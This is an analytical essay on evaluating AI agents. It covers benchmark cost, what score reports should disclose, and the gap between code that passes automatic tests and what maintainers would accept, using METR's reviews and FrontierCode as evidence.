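The simplest way to save money is to run fewer tasks. Running a random quarter of OSWorld 2.0 with Opus 4.8 would cut the cost to about $1,950 but double the standard error to 7.8 points, which might still be precise enough to tell a strong agent from a very weak one. A carefully chosen subset can do better than a random one, and *cua-speedrun* (2026), which measures the speed of desktop agents, uses a representative subset of OSWorld. The tester should check such a subset against full results from models that weren't used to choose it, just as PACE tests its questions on a held-out model.

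Stopping runs early can also save money. Huang and colleagues end a run as soon as the agent fails a segment, since the run can no longer pass the whole task, but they then don't learn whether the agent could have completed the later segments. On most desktop tasks, it is also hard to know when a run can no longer succeed, because the agent may still correct an earlier mistake.

A tester can instead stop the whole comparison once one agent is far enough ahead, but must fix the stopping rule in advance. Someone who checks the scores after every task and stops at the first promising lead will often pick a winner by luck.

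A cheap proxy such as PACE can screen out the clearly weaker models in a long list before the expensive test, but its errors are too large to choose between close competitors.

Parallel testing saves time but not necessarily money. Kapoor and colleagues used hundreds of virtual machines to cut an evaluation from weeks to hours. After paying for the runs, they found that one harness had leaked benchmark data to the agent, so they had to discard its results. Reading the logs of a small trial run before starting the full test is probably the best way to save money.

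### What a report must disclose

Someone reading a score needs enough information to judge whether another score is comparable. A useful report gives:

- the exact model version, the dates of the runs and the reasoning setting
- the harness and its version, the tools available, and whether the agent could send several actions per turn
- the limits on turns, time and output
- the processor cores, the reserved memory and the point at which the system kills the container
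- the benchmark release, the tasks included and any repairs the tester made
- the number of runs per task, the result for each task, and the margin of error
- how the tester counted crashes, timeouts and refusals
- the cost per task, with the date of the prices and any discounts

*Accelerate Bench* (2026), a benchmark for speeding up programs, shows that a paper can describe much of its test setup in a few paragraphs. It names the harness for each of its twelve agents and gives the processor model, four or eight cores per task, 4 to 32 GiB of memory and an eight-hour time limit. It excludes runs that an outside service interrupted, but counts those in which the agent itself used up the memory. It also states that its reasoning settings don't give every model the same amount of computation.

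Comparisons published by companies are often harder to interpret. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), which introduces two coding models, acknowledges that harnesses, sandbox resources and sampling settings can change scores drastically. To avoid handicapping competitors, it mostly uses the scores they announced. It tests the Laguna models in their developers' own harness, with repairs to some of the tasks. Each company's model therefore gets a setup that its makers chose, but any of these differences could produce a small lead.

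*OSWORLD 2.0* reports its turn limit, pauses, output limits, type of cloud machine and benchmark release, but leaves it slightly unclear how its best-known result, 20.6%, was calculated. One complete run of 108 tasks could give 20.4% (22 tasks) or 21.3% (23 tasks), but not 20.6%. The figure could be an average of several runs, or it could leave out a task, since 22 out of 107 is 20.6%. The difference hardly affects the score, but a reader can't calculate the margin of error without knowing how many runs the score includes.

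## How well do automatically checked tasks represent real work?

A program can grade an expense claim because the claim has a correct amount and account code. It can't easily grade related decisions, such as whether the conference was worth attending or whether a manager should make an exception for a late receipt. Reasonable people disagree about these, and sometimes nobody knows the right answer until months later, so benchmark builders mostly leave them out. A benchmark can use a realistic computer and grade its tasks correctly, yet still cover only part of an office worker's job.

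### How the need for a check changes the task

Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) require each new task in Agents' Last Exam to match professional practice, take an expert a substantial amount of time, and produce something that a program or an unambiguous set of criteria can check. They reject "Design an RPG game with monsters" because it gives a grader no objective target. They accept a task in which the agent rebuilds an existing role-playing game, because a program can compare the maps, characters and events with the original. The agent still has to operate the software, but it doesn't have to invent a game that people would want to play.

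OSWorld 2.0 and Thinkingbox both dropped tasks with too many acceptable results. Negotiation tasks can still be graded automatically if they end in a number, as in Vending-Bench 2, where agents bargain with simulated suppliers for a year. But the score is the bank balance at the end of that year, so an agent isn't penalized for angering a supplier it would need the year after.

Quality control can remove most candidate tasks. *SciWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark of laboratory research, accepted 98 of 647 candidates (15%). Reviewers judged tasks on scientific validity, realism, complete instructions and resistance to shortcuts, so the count doesn't show how many failed because nobody could grade them. Still, the accepted tasks are probably tidier than most laboratory work.

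Adding more checkable tasks to a benchmark doesn't correct the bias from leaving out work that can't be checked automatically. Suppose half of a job consists of checkable tasks, and an agent succeeds on 80% of them. Its success rate on the whole job could be anywhere from 40%, if it fails at everything else, to 90%, if it succeeds at everything else. A benchmark with ten times as many checkable tasks would estimate the 80% more precisely, but the range would stay about as wide.

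### Code that passes the tests but not the review

The best evidence on whether work that passes automatic checks is also acceptable comes from programming, because open-source projects already have maintainers who review each proposed change and decide whether to merge it into the official code. They want the change to work, but they also want other programmers to be able to understand and extend it.

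METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared automated tests with human review on 18 issues from two large projects. The issues had taken the projects' own programmers 1.3 hours on average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests 38% of the time. METR's researchers then reviewed 15 submissions, four of which had passed the tests, and found none ready to merge. All four that passed lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one had a fault in its core functionality that the project's tests had missed. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each one.

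Four submissions is a very small sample. If half of all passing submissions were good enough to merge, a reviewer would still reject all four about 6% of the time. The reviewers also weren't the projects' maintainers.

METR ran a larger comparison in March 2026, with four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 changes by five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. Of the models' changes, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, so a rejection doesn't always mean that the work is bad. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, which would turn a raw rate of 34% into an adjusted rate of 50%.

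Even after the adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. The models' adjusted acceptance rate averaged 24 percentage points below their pass rate on the tests, and the raw rate was 35 points below. Some rejected changes had only stylistic problems, but others broke code elsewhere or didn't solve the original problem.

This is strong evidence that the tests overstated the quality of these models' first submissions. It is weaker evidence about what the models could do, because the agents had one attempt, while a human programmer normally revises a change after a reviewer comments on it. All five models also date from 2025 or earlier.

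Tests can also reject correct solutions, as in the Pylint problem. METR's maintainers found this error in one of the 27 problems they checked for it. On these projects, the tests were more often too lenient than too strict.

### FrontierCode and the maintainer's standard

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, tried to build the maintainer's judgement into the grader. More than 20 maintainers wrote tasks for projects they look after and spent over 40 hours on each task (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). The maintainer lists the criteria for a good solution and marks as blockers those that a submission must meet to be merged. A submission that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets.

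Programs do as much of the checking as possible. They run the project's tests, confirm that the agent changed only what it needed to, and run the agent's own tests on the original code, where those tests should fail. A model judge assesses style and design. If a good solution uses function names that differ from those in the tests, another model can edit the tests to match, which avoids the fault in the Pylint problem.

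In one task, the agent has to write a function that prints warnings and then use it throughout a C++ program. For warnings with several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and the old method for the rest. The program prints the same text either way, so a test of its output would pass. But if someone later changed the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line of each message would go there. The maintainer had classed this mistake as a blocker, meaning it had to be fixed before the code could be accepted.

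Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0*, released in October 2026, requires larger changes and has 43% more blockers. It also puts more weight on thoroughness. For example, an agent told about a bug in one place should also find and fix it in similar code elsewhere.

| Model | Score on 1.1 | Score on 2.0 | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
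| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

In November, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on version 2.0. None of these figures measures the share of changes that a maintainer would merge. A submission that clears every blocker earns at most one point and often less, so the share of submissions that clear every blocker is at least as high as the score. For Opus 5.5, that share is at least 45.5%.

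Cognition trained its own model, SWE-2, from Kimi K3, according to *Introducing SWE-2* (2026). SWE-2 scores about six points higher than Kimi K3 on both versions of Cognition's benchmark, so the gain from that training carried over to the new tasks. This counts against the possibility that SWE-2's score fell steeply because Cognition had fitted the model to the older version.

A score of 45% is hard to interpret without a score for human work. In 80% of the FrontierCode 2.0 tasks, the reference solution differs from the change that the project merged, in some cases because Cognition's audit found problems in the merged code. Some changes that passed real review would therefore probably fail this benchmark, and its standard may be stricter than the one maintainers usually apply.

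Tasks graded by ordinary tests can be just as hard as FrontierCode's, so low scores on FrontierCode also don't prove that agents find quality harder than correctness. GPT-6 Astra scored 53.3% on FrontierCode 1.1 and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4, which is graded by programs. SWE-2 scored 50.0% and 27.3% on the same two benchmarks. Comparing quality with correctness requires grading the same work for both, as METR did.

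In *CoworkerBench* (2026), business and finance professionals with an AI assistant met 58.7% of the automatic checks on a set of office workdays, while the best model, working alone, met 93.7% on the same tasks. The model may have been more thorough, but the checks may also include details that an employer wouldn't mind being left out. The sample was small, and the researchers chose tasks that need no specialist expertise, so the result is weak evidence about the work that companies hire specialists to do.

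### From a set of tasks to a share of the economy

Some benchmark developers match tasks to occupations to support their claim that the tasks represent economically important work. Sun and colleagues start from two US government systems that classify occupations and describe the work involved. They leave out sectors whose main work isn't digital and group the rest into 13 industries with 55 subfields. More than 250 experts helped develop the tasks, many of which come from projects that took the experts days or weeks.

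*OSWorld 2.0* estimates the economic value of its tasks. It assigns each task to an occupation group, using keyword and application rules written with help from GPT-5.5, and takes the group's wages as a stand-in for economic output. By this measure, document preparation accounts for 23.8% of the benchmark's value, software and databases for 17.8%, and finance and operations analysis for 16.3%. The paper labels some of the matches as low-confidence because a task such as reformatting a file could belong to several occupations.

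Matching tasks to occupations is a good way to find neglected fields. Sun and colleagues found that 16 earlier benchmarks together had no tasks in 13 of the 55 subfields. But a few tasks are enough to count a subfield as covered. Agents' Last Exam had 1,167 tasks that passed quality control, or about 21 per subfield. If an agent succeeds on about half of 21 tasks, the standard error is about 11 percentage points, so its score for one subfield would be very rough.

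The step from occupations to wages is much weaker, because wages pay for everything that people in an occupation do. Suppose accountants earn $100 billion a year, and a benchmark's only accounting task is matching receipts to bank charges. If accountants spend 5% of their time matching receipts, the task covers at most $5 billion of work, not the $100 billion implied by counting the whole occupation. Even an agent that always completed the task might not create $5 billion of value, because someone may still have to check its work, and accountants may not be able to use the time it saves.

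The percentages in *OSWORLD 2.0* also show how the value assigned to 108 tasks is divided among occupations, not how much of the economy those tasks cover. Trained annotators produced about 90% of the tasks, so the wages are those of professions whose members mostly didn't choose the tasks.

Sun and colleagues suggest cautiously that if agents pass their exam, progress "may begin to register as real economic transformation". In their June 2026 results, agents fully passed less than 1% of the hardest tasks on average. A near-perfect score would be good evidence that agents can produce many kinds of professional file to a given specification, but it wouldn't show that they can work out what a client needs, persuade a colleague, or recognise that a project is a mistake.

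### Programs, experts and rubrics

A benchmark needs another way of grading to cover work that can't be checked automatically. In GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of professional work, experts compare a model's deliverable with one made by a human professional. An art director can say which of two brochures is better without listing in advance everything that makes a brochure good. But experts can disagree, and a polished layout may hide a mistake that takes an hour to find.

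Expert comparison also costs money for every new agent. FrontierCode's first version had 150 tasks and ran each model five times on each task at every reasoning setting, which produced 750 submissions per model at each setting. If a maintainer needed 20 minutes for each submission, reviewing one model at one setting would take 250 hours. Preparing the tasks and criteria took at least 6,000 hours, but Cognition can reuse them for every later model.

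Rubrics, which list the criteria for each score, fall between these methods. *LH-Bench* (Gupta and Chandwani, 2026) uses them for two kinds of work that tests grade badly: turning visual designs into working web pages, and making animated course material from a set of sources. For example, a web page can run without errors but still break the company's design rules.

In *LH-Bench*, experts write a guide to the recommended workflow. The agent works from this guide, and model judges later score how well the agent followed it. The criteria refer to events that a judge can find in the log, such as the agent recording the shared colours and fonts before building the parts of the page. When three judge models scored the same 92 runs, their agreement (kappa) was 0.46 with rubrics written by a language model and 0.60 with the experts' rubrics. Human preferences also supported the main division in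 the ranking.

The experts' rubrics therefore made the judges more consistent, but still much less consistent than a deterministic grader. The judges could also agree and still be wrong, since three language models may share a bias. Because these rubrics score the process, an agent can lose points for building an equally good page in a different order. Gupta and Chandwani limit this problem by scoring the finished page separately.

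Judges that rely on details missing from the instruction can also be unfair. In *Benchmark Factory* (2026), engineers reviewed 58 verdicts from an automatic grader of code changes and rated 40 correct, 13 arguable and five wrong. In all five wrong verdicts, the grader rejected an agent's work on a task whose description left out details of the real change. FrontierCode's thoroughness criteria could be unfair in the same way. Cognition argues that an agent can infer these requirements from the instruction and the existing code, but what an agent should be able to infer is a matter of judgement.

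| Method | Consistency | Cost | Breadth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic checks | The same result always gets the same score | High to build, low to reuse | Work with a bounded set of correct results |
| Expert comparison | Experts may disagree, and panels change | Experts must review every new agent's work | Any work that an expert can judge from the result |
| Rubric with model judges | Better with expert criteria, but judges still differ | Expert time to write the rubric, then a small charge per run | Open-ended work whose standards experts can write down |

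All three methods usually evaluate work soon after the agent finishes it. An expert can predict that a piece of code will be hard to maintain, but only later use can confirm that prediction.

### Is the gap growing?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. Newsroom America plausibly attributes this to reinforcement learning, which has driven much of the progress in coding and maths, where programs can check answers, but is harder to apply when success is unclear or slow to confirm. METR found that none of the evaluations designed by models was useful, which fits this view. But Kinniment and colleagues also report that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks.

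Both readings can be true, because agents can improve at open-ended work but improve more at checkable work. Whether the gap is growing also depends on how we measure it. Suppose maintainers always accept half of the changes that pass the tests. If the pass rate rises from 40% to 80%, the acceptance rate rises from 20% to 40%. The gap doubles from 20 to 40 percentage points, but the share of passing changes that maintainers accept stays the same.

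METR found this kind of widening in its 2026 comparison, where adjusted acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the pass rate. The evidence is weak, because the standard error was 5.5 points. When METR counted only models that led the field when released, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

To get better evidence, researchers would choose tasks from real work before asking whether a program could check them. Several generations of agents and a group of human professionals would do the same tasks, and experts would judge all the submissions together without knowing who made them. Judging old and new work at the same time would keep a change in the experts' standards from being mistaken for a change in the agents.

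Where tests exist, the most useful figure would be the share of passing work that experts accept. If that share stayed flat or fell as pass rates rose, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's view would look stronger. If it rose towards the rate for human work, agents would be closing the gap. For work that no program can check, researchers could track how often experts prefer the agent's work to a professional's. They should also let agents revise their work after comments, as people do, and follow some of it for a year to see, for example, how often projects have to remove code they had accepted.
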